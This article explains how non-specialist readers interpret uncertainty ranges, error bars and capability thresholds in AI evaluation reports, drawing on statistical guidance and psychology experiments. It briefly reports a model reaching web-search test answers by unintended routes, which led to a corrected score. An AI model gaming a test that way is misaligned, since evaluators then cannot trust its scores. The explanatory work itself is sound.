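# How lay readers interpret uncertainty ranges in AI evaluation reports and whether the ranges affect release decisions

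## What a range in an AI evaluation report tells the reader

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish many of the results. In a typical test, called an evaluation, the model attempts anywhere from a dozen to several thousand questions or tasks, and the evaluators count its successes. The published score may appear alone, such as 70%, or with a margin, such as 70% ± 6%. The margin is there because a test covers only some of the questions the evaluators could have asked, and because a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Many people who rely on these figures have no training in statistics. How they interpret the margins, and whether the margins affect the decision to release a model, depends on psychology and company policy as much as on mathematics.

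The public sees the results mainly in the model card or system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to describe its test results, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to more than 120 pages. Google DeepMind split the equivalent material for Gemini 3 Pro across a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods, according to the essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Outside evaluators also write reports. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how the firm turns test results into levels of ability, which then feed into a risk assessment.

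A lay reader of an AI evaluation report is anyone who reads it without training in statistics or AI evaluation. Some hold senior positions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sent a report of the model's test scores to its chief executive, its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Procurement officers need scores to choose between products, and NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises the US standards institute's statistical guidance, lists them among its intended readers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the subject to people who work in policy. Campaigners read system cards to grade the companies, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Journalists, legislators and ordinary users read the same documents with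 less time and usually less help.

### One score and three meanings of "±"

If a model answers 140 of 200 independent questions correctly, its score of 70% is a point estimate, the single best value for the share of all similar questions it would get right. Another 200 questions would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far the score would vary between such samples. For right-or-wrong questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points.

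Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives the 95% confidence interval, here about 64% to 76%. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in this particular range. A 95% credible interval does support that more natural reading, but only given a statistical model and a prior assumption about which values were likely before the test. If every value was equally likely beforehand, the credible interval for 140 out of 200 is about 63% to 76%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people commonly mistake confidence intervals for credible ones. On a test of this size, with no strong prior information, the mistake makes little difference to the numbers.

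The standard deviation is another matter. It measures how far individual results spread around their average, and it does not shrink as the test grows. When 70% of the questions score 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is about 46 points. All three quantities can stand behind the same sign:

| What "±" stands for | Printed result | Range the reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the question scores | 70% ± 46 | 24% to 116% |
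| Standard error | 70% ± 3.2 | 67% to 73% |
| 95% confidence interval | 70% ± 6.4 | 64% to 76% |

A reader can spot the mistake in the first row because 116% is impossible, but the second row has no such clue. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is, because a range of one standard error either side of the estimate captures the true value in only about 68% of repeated samples.

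In AI papers, "standard deviation" often means the spread between repeated runs of one test, which reflects the model's inconsistency and not the choice of questions. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) prints the deviation between runs, the standard error and the 95% interval in separate columns, and the deviation is sometimes larger than the standard error and sometimes smaller. Anthropic's 2025 card reports that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of requests that broke the company's usage rules. The table's caption explains the bold type and the underlining but not the "±".

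A reader also needs to know what quantity the interval estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the guidance that NIST summarises, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a standard test) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a buyer cares only about those 200 questions, the interval is narrower because it reflects only the variation between attempts, not the chance involved in choosing the questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Most lay readers presumably want to know about the wider population, so they need the wider interval.

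### Related questions and paired comparisons

The standard error is 3.2 points only if the questions are independent, and often they are not. A reading test may contain ten questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will tend to miss all ten, so the answers provide less information than answers to ten unrelated questions. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary one for how closely scores within a group move together. Suppose the 200 questions came in 20 groups of ten. If the answers within each group were unrelated, the standard error would still be 3.2 points. If they were always all right or all wrong, the test would be equivalent to 20 questions, with a standard error of about 10 points and an interval from 50% to 90%. Real tests fall in between. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied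 the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test, by 1.9 on a set of school maths problems in many languages, and by 3 on another reading test.

A 95% interval can contain the true score far less than 95% of the time if it treats related problems as independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 maths problems to test a small language model. The score had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. A 95% interval computed as if the problems were independent contained the true score in 99% of draws in the first case but only 51% in the second. The interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so a reader could not tell from its width that it was less reliable in the second.

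When problems share a source, the standard correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between them. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so ten variants per template give a factor of about 2.8. Widening the intervals by that factor brought their coverage back close to 95% for scores based on single attempts. Templates are an extreme case. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Readers can't judge the size of this effect from the interval alone, which is a good reason to follow Miller's advice and print the number of groups beside the number of questions.

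One model can be significantly better than another even when their ranges overlap, so checking for overlap, though natural, is the wrong way to compare them. Suppose a second model scores 76% on the same 200 questions. Its interval runs from 70% to 82%, which overlaps the first model's 64% to 76%. If one treats the scores as unrelated, the six-point difference has a standard error of 4.4 points and an interval from −3 to +15, so the models might be equal. But both models answered the same questions, and many of them will have been hard for both. Miller therefore takes the difference question by question, which cancels out the shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.6 between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.8 points and the interval becomes +0.5 to +11.5, so the second model is better at the usual level of significance.

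Miller's example of two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how much a table of scores without uncertainty ranges can mislead. Dreadnought wins two of three tests, but when the models are compared question by question, only Galleon's single win is distinguishable from noise. Miller also calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference four times in five. The inputs are illustrative and seem to contain an error (the stated spread and correlation give a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions), but many specialised tests have far fewer questions than either figure.

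### Small tests

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller about how many results are enough. Tests of dangerous or expert abilities are expensive to write, so they are short. One in Anthropic's 2025 card has 33 questions on biological weapons. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with a preset true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that grows as tests get shorter.

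The formula fails when a model's score is 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, p is zero, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but twenty failures do not prove that the model can never succeed. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with credible intervals, avoids this problem by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed score. At a true rate of 16%, the standard error would be about 8 points, so a score of zero is about two standard errors away, just close enough for the interval to include 16%. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 20 therefore runs from 0% to 16%. For 140 out of 200, it is almost the same as the usual interval.

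Later work largely agrees. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and also settled on the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluations, also uses it for accuracy. Arawjo is more critical of the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples a test's own results, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly all the simulations. For paired comparisons, Arawjo prefers a different method from the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues propose, so the best choice there is not entirely settled. Arawjo's software prints no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

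### Thresholds, and the errors outside the interval

Short tests matter because developers use them to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or no release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation non-profit METR, covers the policies of 12 companies, most of which contain such thresholds. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below the threshold, and a rule-in evaluation that it has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most of its evaluations were rule-out evaluations, since rule-in evaluations set a higher standard and typically involve trials with human participants. On one pair of virology tasks, scores under 50% counted towards ruling the danger out, scores over 80% counted towards ruling it in, and scores in between meant more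 testing was needed.

All the intervals described so far cover sampling error, which comes from chance in which questions the evaluators asked and how the model answered. Asking more questions reduces this error but doesn't correct errors that push the score in one direction, so the interval narrows around the wrong value when those errors are present.

Weak elicitation is the most worrying of these problems for a rule-out evaluation. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A model that is given poor instructions, has no tools or often refuses will score below its real ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore requires proper elicitation for a valid result. Anthropic's testers used versions of Claude without the safeguards where they could, gave them specialised tools and revised the instructions after studying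 failures. A standard error doesn't measure how much ability remains hidden after such efforts.

Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score without widening its range. Suppose leaks lift a model from 60% to 70% on a test of 2,000 questions. The 95% interval is then 68% to 72%, which is correctly computed, but its lower end is eight points above the model's true score. Known corrections can be much smaller. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on a web-search test from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. But a developer can correct only the cases it finds. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST's July 2026 evaluation programme keeps its test data from developers for this reason.

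The grader may also err, especially when it is another AI model. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones turns a true score of 20% into a reported 42%, and a longer test does not correct this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for it using a sample of answers whose correct grades are known, and includes the uncertainty from that sample in the interval. Even with unlimited test questions, the interval has a minimum width, which only checking the grader on more answers can reduce.

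The widest gap is between the test and the danger itself. Evaluators cannot let anyone build a weapon, so they design proxy tasks, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes, and infer the danger from those. A test can overstate or understate the danger. OpenAI warns in its card for GPT-5.5 that the error rates on a deliberately difficult set of conversations do not represent average use, so a reader who took them for everyday failure rates would be too alarmed. For biological weapons, the inference takes more steps. Anthropic measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it, by having participants write plans. It called such text-based trials much weaker proxies for real scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, materials and persistence. The company was not sure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and based its best estimates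 on a separate probabilistic model.

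## Experiments on the distribution readers assume behind a range

Suppose a developer gives a model 42 dangerous tasks, the model completes 23 of them, and the developer reports a success rate of 40% to 70%. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards if the true rate is above 65%. A reader can't tell how likely that is from the two ends of the range alone. The reader also needs to know which values between them are more likely. If the report doesn't explain this, the reader has to guess, and that guess is the reader's assumed distribution.

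If every value from 40% to 70% is equally likely (a uniform distribution), the chance that the true value exceeds the 65% limit is 17%, because 5 of the 30 points lie above it. A normal distribution, or bell curve, puts more of the probability in the middle. If 95% of it lies between 40% and 70%, the standard deviation is 15/1.96, or about 7.7 points. The limit is then 1.3 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of exceeding it is 10%. Some readers may think that the true value lies near one end or the other, which gives a U-shaped distribution. For the arcsine distribution, a standard U-shaped curve, the chance is 1 − (2/π) arcsin √(25/30), or 27%. If the probability rises steadily from zero at 40% to a peak at 70%, the chance is 1 − (25/30)², or 31%. If it falls steadily from a peak at 40% to zero at 70%, the chance is (5/30)², or 3%.

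| Assumed distribution | Values the reader thinks most likely | Chance that the true rate is above 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Near 40% | 3% |
| Normal | Near 55% | 10% |
| Uniform | All equally likely | 17% |
| U-shaped | Near 40% or near 70% | 27% |
| Rising | Near 70% | 31% |

A board that accepts a chance of up to one in five would go ahead if its members pictured a bell curve, but not if they pictured a U-shaped distribution.

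No single shape is right for every range in an AI report, because a bell curve is about right for a score in the middle of the scale but not for one near 0% or 100%. For the model that failed all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, the most likely true rate is zero, and higher rates are steadily less likely. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true rate is above 8% is 0.92²¹, or about 17%. A reader who pictured a bell curve across the Wilson interval of 0% to 16% would put that chance at 50%.

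### The shapes people choose

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people perceive the distribution behind a numerical range. Perceptions varied substantially between people but seemed not to depend much on whether the range was for a probability or an outcome. The second finding helps in applying the work to AI, since evaluators report both probabilities, such as success rates, and outcomes, such as the number of hours a task takes.

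In a later experiment on medical evidence, participants saw estimates of how well medicines worked. At the end, they answered a question adapted from Dieckmann and colleagues about whether all the numbers in the range were equally likely, or whether those in the middle, at the low end or at the high end were more likely. Among people who had seen a range, 63.2% chose the middle, 20.1% equally likely, 10.5% the low end and 5.7% the high end. People who had seen two conflicting estimates instead of a range answered in nearly the same proportions. Showing the numbers in a table, a bar graph or an array of icons made little difference.

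The researchers counted the middle answer as a normal distribution, although it fits any curve with a single peak. They offered no answer for people who thought both ends more likely than the middle, so the results can't show how many people assume a U-shaped distribution. If readers of the invented AI test divided the same way, most would estimate a chance near the correct 10%, a fifth would be nearer 17%, and about one in eighteen would be nearer 31%. But readers associate different things with a range for a medicine's effect than with a range for a dangerous ability, so the proportions may not transfer.

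Part of the variation comes from what the writer prints beside the range. Dieckmann and colleagues found that including a best estimate made people more likely to see a roughly normal distribution. When the distribution is in fact roughly normal, "55% (40% to 70%)" is therefore less likely to be misread than "40% to 70%". Developers who print a score with a "±" already include a best estimate. Those who print only the lowest and highest scores from several attempts do not, but there may be no reason to think the middle of that range is more likely.

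Simple graphs also reduced the differences between readers. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, draws on Dieckmann's studies to advise communicators not to use a box plot for a range unless words or another graphic describe the distribution. A box plot shows an average efficiently, but a density graph, whose curve is higher over the more likely values, conveys the distribution better. The guidance also recommends a central estimate, a confidence interval and an explanation of how to interpret the range.

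### Readers who believe the highest number

When a range describes a hazard, many people focus most on the top of it. The main evidence comes from Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, who surveyed 949 volunteers in Oregon between 1993 and 1995. Their summary of the research, *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (2003), reports that about half the respondents said they would believe that the highest number "is the correct one".

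Taken literally, that would make half of all readers certain that the model in the invented test is over its limit, since 70% is above 65%. This is unlikely, because the same summary reports that when Johnson and Slovic asked people to estimate the risk to the community themselves, only 14% put it at or above the top of the government's range. People can agree with a statement about the highest number without basing their own estimate on it. The 14% figure is probably the better guide to how many people reason from the upper end alone, though the others may still lean towards it.

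In four surveys by Johnson and Slovic, each volunteer read one simulated news story and then answered a questionnaire. *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1995) reports the first three surveys, and *Lay views on uncertainty in environmental health risk assessment* (1998) reports the fourth, of 280 people. Their project report, *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1994), gives more detail. In the second survey, 180 people read about an imaginary chemical, "butydin", that had leaked from a waste site into drinking water. The story put the extra risk of cancer at one in a thousand or one in a million. Half the versions added that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the estimate. Among readers who correctly identified which kind of figure they had seen, 34% of those given a range rated the risk as high, compared with 14% of those given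 a single number. Johnson and Slovic suggest that readers given a range may have put more weight on its upper end.

That comparison covers only 92 of the 180 people. Leaving out everyone who misread the story may have made the two groups different in other ways, which weakens the result. A later survey of 217 people explained more fully why the risk was uncertain. Leaving out those who misread the story, range readers again thought the risk was higher. The range had almost no other effect in that survey.

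Some readers in the second survey confused ranges with single numbers. Among people who had noticed that the story gave a risk, 20% of those who had read a range said it was a single number, and 48% of those who had read a single number said it was a range. Every story also mentioned that an American's overall risk of cancer is about one in four, and Johnson and Slovic think some readers combined the two figures into a range. A page of a system card can hold dozens of scores, so its readers have many more chances to make the same mistake. A developer would have to check that readers have seen the range before asking what shape they assume for the distribution behind it.

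Johnson and Slovic asked two focus groups, with 13 members in all, why anyone would favour the top of a range. The members read a story with a best estimate of one in a thousand and a range from zero to one in a hundred, and many of them stressed the one in a hundred. One had ignored the zero because nobody would have reported the matter if there were no risk. In the surveys, half the respondents agreed that the government announces an environmental problem only when the risk is high. This inference is reasonable if officials keep quiet about small risks. It is weaker for a company that publishes the same set of tests with every model, including reassuring results, so readers of AI reports may favour the top less. Readers who suspect a company of playing down danger might still favour it.

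The same story shows how a lopsided range can mislead even a reader who doesn't focus on the top. If all values from zero to one in a hundred were equally likely, the average risk would be one in 200, five times the best estimate. The graphic in the story encouraged this reading because it placed one in a thousand halfway up the scale, and focus-group members took it to mean that every value was equally likely. Most members of the group that saw a bell curve instead found it more useful, although it confused a few. The participants were thirteen young, well-educated people from one city, too few to show how common any reading is. AI developers also publish ratios, such as uplift, whose ranges can extend much further above the best estimate than below it. A reader who takes the midpoint of such a range as the estimate will get too high a number.

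People also do not apply one rule to every range. Viscusi and his co-authors asked what single risk people would treat as equivalent to an uncertain one, and found that the answer depended greatly on the amount and kind of uncertainty.

### Why 95% intervals mislead people about the middle

AI papers usually print 95% intervals. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested whether the choice of percentage affects the shape of the distribution readers infer. They told 200 psychology students an imaginary town's average annual rainfall and the chance that any year's total would fall within a certain distance of it. The four versions gave a 95% chance of a total within 12 inches of the average, 90% within 10 inches, 75% within 7 and 60% within 5. All four describe nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches.

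The students then estimated the chance that next year's total would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers are about 38%, 68% and 86%, regardless of which interval a student had seen. Rinne and Mazzocco dropped six students whose answers were incomplete or incoherent, then determined whether each remaining student's three estimates best matched a normal curve, a more sharply peaked curve or a uniform distribution.

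| Interval the students saw | Normal | Sharply peaked | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance, within 5 inches | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| 75% chance, within 7 inches | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 90% chance, within 10 inches | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% chance, within 12 inches | 20% | 32% | 48% |

With the 95% interval, nearly half the students gave answers that best fitted a uniform distribution, even though they had both a best estimate and a stated confidence level. A best estimate helped Dieckmann's readers, but it is evidently not enough by itself.

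The likely cause is that the ends of a 95% interval lie in the tails of the curve, where there is little probability. Narrowing the interval from 12 inches to 10 on each side removes a sixth of its width but only five points of probability. People who expect probability to shrink in proportion to width will subtract too much. They would put the chance of a total within 6 inches, half of 12, at 47.5%, half of 95%. Students in the uniform group answered about 48% on average, 20 points too low. The estimate for a student of average mathematical skill was 58% instead of 68%.

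Even the students whose answers fitted a bell curve made it too wide when they had seen the 95% interval. Their curves had an average standard deviation of 7.8 inches. Readers who widened the curve for the invented AI test by the same proportion would put the chance of exceeding the 65% limit at about 15% instead of 10%, close to the answer from a uniform distribution.

Rinne and Mazzocco therefore suggest 75% intervals for descriptive use, but these have a serious drawback when a score is near a limit. In the AI example, the 75% interval runs from about 46% to 64%, just below the limit of 65%. Readers who treat the ends as the lowest and highest possible values would conclude that the model is safely under the limit, when there is still a one-in-ten chance that it isn't. Hart and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in food safety. A narrower range gives less extreme numbers to the minority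 of readers who focus on the ends, but it exposes the agency to criticism for leaving out higher values that appear in the full assessment. An evaluator could print both intervals, though Rinne and Mazzocco showed their students only one at a time.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to AI reports. The students had at most 15 to 20 seconds for each set of estimates, which discouraged calculation, while a board member reading a briefing paper has longer. Rinne and Mazzocco fitted their curves to only three answers per interval, and all three shapes often fitted well, so some of the classifications are close to arbitrary. They also asked only about distances on both sides of the average together, so the answers cannot show whether a student thought high totals were more likely than low ones.

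Next year's rainfall also differs from a model's true success rate because it is a future event that varies by chance, while the success rate is a present fact that the evaluators have not fully established. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty and note that researchers have studied how people respond to the second much less. Rinne and Mazzocco suspected that their findings would hold for interval estimates in general, which is plausible because their reasoning about the tails applies equally to a test score.

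### Does numeracy help?

Findings from the two lines of research seem to conflict on numeracy, or skill with numbers. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to see a roughly normal distribution. Rinne and Mazzocco gave their students a ten-question maths test and found that high scorers were more accurate overall but more likely to infer a uniform distribution.

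Pooling Rinne and Mazzocco's counts over all four intervals removes part of the conflict:

| Maths score | Normal | Sharply peaked | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Middle | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| High | 37% | 22% | 40% |

High scorers inferred both the normal and the uniform distribution more often than other students did. They avoided the sharply peaked curve, which reflects too much confidence that the result will be close to the average. The two studies agree on the narrow point that numerate people infer a normal distribution more often.

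Some conflict remains, because students who pictured either a normal curve or a sharply peaked one would say that the middle values are more likely. If Rinne and Mazzocco's students had been asked which values are more likely and had answered in line with their estimates, 70% of the low scorers but only 60% of the high scorers would have chosen the middle, which is the opposite of Dieckmann's result.

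The difference between the tasks probably explains why the results differ. Someone who has to say which values are more likely can rely on a general idea of how measurements behave, and numerate people are more likely to know the bell curve. Someone who has to produce three percentages in a few seconds needs a method. Rinne and Mazzocco think that students with good maths used proportional arithmetic when the interval was hard to interpret, so their answers looked uniform whatever they believed about rainfall. They did not test this conjecture, but it is consistent with how close the uniform answers were to what simple proportion would give.

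Readers of an AI report may face either task. A journalist who describes a score as "probably around 55%" needs only the general idea. A board member who has to judge the chance that a model is over a limit needs a number, and is in a position more like the students'. A board member who is confident with numbers may then calculate the chance incorrectly. Evaluators would do better to calculate it themselves and print it in the report.

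In the rainfall experiment, there was no detectable difference in accuracy between students who had taken a statistics course and those who had not. Rinne and Mazzocco warn that their question was crude, since it asked only whether a student had ever taken such a course. All the participants were students at a leading public university, so the low scorers were not typical of people who struggle with numbers. Still, the experiment gives little reason to assume that a board member who once took statistics will read a 95% interval correctly.

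### Seeing what one wants to see

Readers' motivations and worldviews also affect the distribution they perceive behind an ambiguous range, as Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) showed in two studies in *Seeing What You Want to See*. More than twenty years earlier, a member of one of Johnson and Slovic's focus groups had raised the same possibility, remarking that a range starting at zero would give plenty of support to people who preferred not to worry.

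A bare range allows this because it is consistent with different assumptions about where the true rate probably lies. In the invented AI test, an investor who wants the model released can assume that the true rate is probably near 40% and put the chance that it exceeds the limit at 3%. A campaigner who distrusts the company can assume that the rate is probably near 70% and put that chance at 31%.

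The effect remained after Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. A company therefore can't expect to avoid it just by choosing directors who are good with numbers or reason well. Directors may also have a larger stake in the answer than anyone in the experiments did. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. For the invented test, a developer could do that by stating that the true rate is most likely to be near 55%, and that values near 40% or 70% are only about a seventh as likely. The investor and the campaigner would then have to dispute the report instead of assuming a distribution it didn't give.

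Hart and colleagues expect a minority of readers to concentrate on the ends of any range, even when it is explained. They give unclear writing as one reason, but also mention distrust of scientific advisers and a deliberate wish to influence political decisions.

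## Experiments on error bars and other graphics

Simple graphs made Dieckmann's readers agree more about the distribution behind a range, but the usual chart of test results causes its own mistakes. The height of each bar shows the average, and a thin line through its top, called the error bar, shows the uncertainty. Like the "±" sign, the error bar can stand for several quantities, and authors often don't specify which. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, examined 46 papers that plotted averages, all from one visualisation conference. More than half used bar charts with error bars, and 22 of the papers left their error bars unlabelled, although the authors were specialists in charts.

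### Values inside the bar

Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar graphs depicting averages are perceptually misinterpreted*, described the within-the-bar bias. If a bar shows an average of 50, people tend to think that a value of 45, which lies inside the bar, is more likely to belong to the underlying data than a value of 55, which lies above it, even though both are equally far from the average. Only the bar's height carries information, but people see the filled area as a container that holds the data.

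Correll and Gleicher tested whether the bias also affects judgments about the true value behind a sample, which is closer to what readers of an AI score must judge. They recruited 96 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw 36 charts, each showing one average with a 95% margin and described as a poll result, a snowfall forecast or the expected payout of a fund. A red dot 5, 10 or 15 points above or below the average marked a possible outcome. Participants guessed whether the real outcome would be higher or lower than the dot, then rated their confidence and the likelihood of the marked outcome on seven-point scales.

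If a poll puts a candidate at 50% and a dot on the chart marks a possible result of 55%, the sensible guess is that the candidate will finish below the dot. People who saw bar charts guessed in the sensible direction in 83.2% of trials, compared with 87% to 89% for people who saw one of three charts that look the same above and below the average. Only the people who saw bar charts rated results below the average as significantly more likely than results above it.

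Printing the margin in words does not solve the problem. In a second experiment, with 48 people, Correll and Gleicher described the possible outcome in text under the chart. With error bars still on the chart, average confidence ratings for outcomes above and below the top of the bar differed by 0.8 of a point. When the margin also appeared only in the text, the bias disappeared, but people guessed in the sensible direction in only 62.2% of trials, compared with 91.6% when they could see the error bars. They were also more confident about these worse guesses (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7).

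Kerns and Wilmer (2021) identified a related mistake, the bar-tip limit error, in which people take the top of the bar for the highest value in the data. Reimann, in *Perception of means in bar charts*, found the within-the-bar bias without the bar-tip limit error. In *The Paradox of Certainty*, participants estimated averages less accurately from bar graphs than from any other graph tested, and many placed the average halfway up the bar despite clear labels. Kang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Bar Graph Averages*, describe a similar shift into the bars when people estimate the average of several bars. The blog Better Posters notes that Kerns and Wilmer do not seem to have tested bars with error bars, which might discourage the bar-tip limit error because they extend above the tip.

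Test scores are partly an exception. On a right-or-wrong test with 200 questions, a bar at 70% shows a count of 140 correct answers, and no single answer can score 65% or 75%. A reader who sees the bar as a stack of correct answers is reading it properly, but the within-the-bar bias can still affect what that reader believes about the true success rate.

The bias may also affect decisions. *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs* (Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely, 2018) describes three experiments on how it affects health decisions. *How graph literacy influences health decision biases*, a research summary from the Institute for Public Relations, reports that the bias can lead to poorer decisions and that dot graphs do not produce it. A developer could therefore easily avoid the bias by plotting each score as a dot with an error bar instead of as a filled bar.

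### Box, gradient and violin plots

The three symmetrical charts in Correll and Gleicher's experiment differ in how much of the distribution they show. The box plot has a box for the middle 50% of the probability and thin lines out to the ends of the 95% interval. The gradient plot is solid across the 95% interval and fades gradually beyond it. The violin plot is a density graph joined to its mirror image, so it is widest at the most likely value and narrows towards the unlikely ones.

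In a third experiment, another 96 people compared two averages, such as the poll shares of two candidates. In 95.4% of trials, they predicted that the leader would win, with no significant difference between charts. Bars led people to expect a more one-sided result, with an average prediction of 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 1.54 for the box and gradient plots and 1.43 for the violin plot. When the difference between the averages was not statistically significant, people who saw bars were also more confident than the others, at 4.42 against 4.15 out of 7.

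These differences are small. Only eight people saw each combination of chart and story, nothing depended on their answers, and Correll and Gleicher acknowledge that the practical effect is hard to determine. They found little difference between gradient and violin plots, so their case against bars is stronger than their case for any particular replacement.

Marking the average may help readers interpret one score but do some harm when they compare two. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four kinds of uncertainty display, each with and without the average. They warn that when a design emphasises averages, people may overlook the uncertainty and judge the size of an effect by the distance between the marks. Dieckmann found that a best estimate helps people to see a bell curve, but that finding concerned a single range.

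### Averages mistaken for individual results

Readers can badly misjudge an effect even with a correct, fully labelled interval if it describes something other than what they want to know. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, told participants they would compete against an equally skilled opponent at sliding a boulder across ice, with 250 "Ice Dollars" for the winner. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres with either boulder.

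Some participants saw a chart of 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the researchers know the average slide. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show how far individual slides vary. Both came from the same 1,000 simulated slides of each boulder:

| Boulder | Average slide | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 m | 99 to 101 m | 70 to 130 m |
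| Special | 104 m | 103 to 105 m | 74 to 134 m |

The standard error is 15.3/√1000, or about 0.5 metres, so the confidence intervals are narrow and far apart. The prediction intervals overlap almost completely. The prize depends on a single slide by each player. The difference between two such slides averages 4 metres but has a standard deviation of 15.3 × √2, or 21.6 metres, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time. If individual slides varied as little as a reader might infer from the confidence intervals, it would win almost every time.

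Hofman and colleagues analysed the 1,743 of 2,351 participants who passed an attention check. Participants who saw confidence intervals estimated on average that they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. Both estimates were too high, but the second was much closer. The difference between the groups was 1.29 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change of chart. Participants who saw confidence intervals were also willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder, compared with 50 in the other group, although its expected benefit was worth only 17.5.

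Captions that described both kinds of interval reduced the effect but did not remove it. The gap in the estimated chance of winning shrank to 0.40 standard deviations, and the amounts people would pay narrowed to 72 and 54 Ice Dollars. Redrawing the axis also helped a little. In a second experiment, with data from 1,830 people, Hofman and colleagues plotted the confidence intervals on an axis long enough to cover the individual slides, which made the gap between the boulders look small. People then offered 70 Ice Dollars on average, less than the 88 offered with the ordinary axis but more than the 52 offered with prediction intervals.

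At the end of the second experiment, participants placed 100 balls in distance bins to show how they thought each boulder's slides would vary. For the 4-metre effect, people who had seen confidence intervals produced distributions with an average standard deviation of about 11 metres, which was too small. People who had seen prediction intervals produced distributions with an average of about 17.5 metres, which was slightly too large. Both groups estimated the average slides well, but those who had seen confidence intervals mistakenly took a precise average as a sign that individual results hardly vary.

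Participants in both experiments answered questions about individual slides, which gave the prediction intervals an advantage. Someone who wants to know whether the special boulder is better on average needs the confidence interval, and Hofman and colleagues agree that replacing confidence intervals everywhere would lose valuable information. They also left open whether experts make the same mistake. Zhang, Heck and colleagues later ran three more preregistered experiments, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes.

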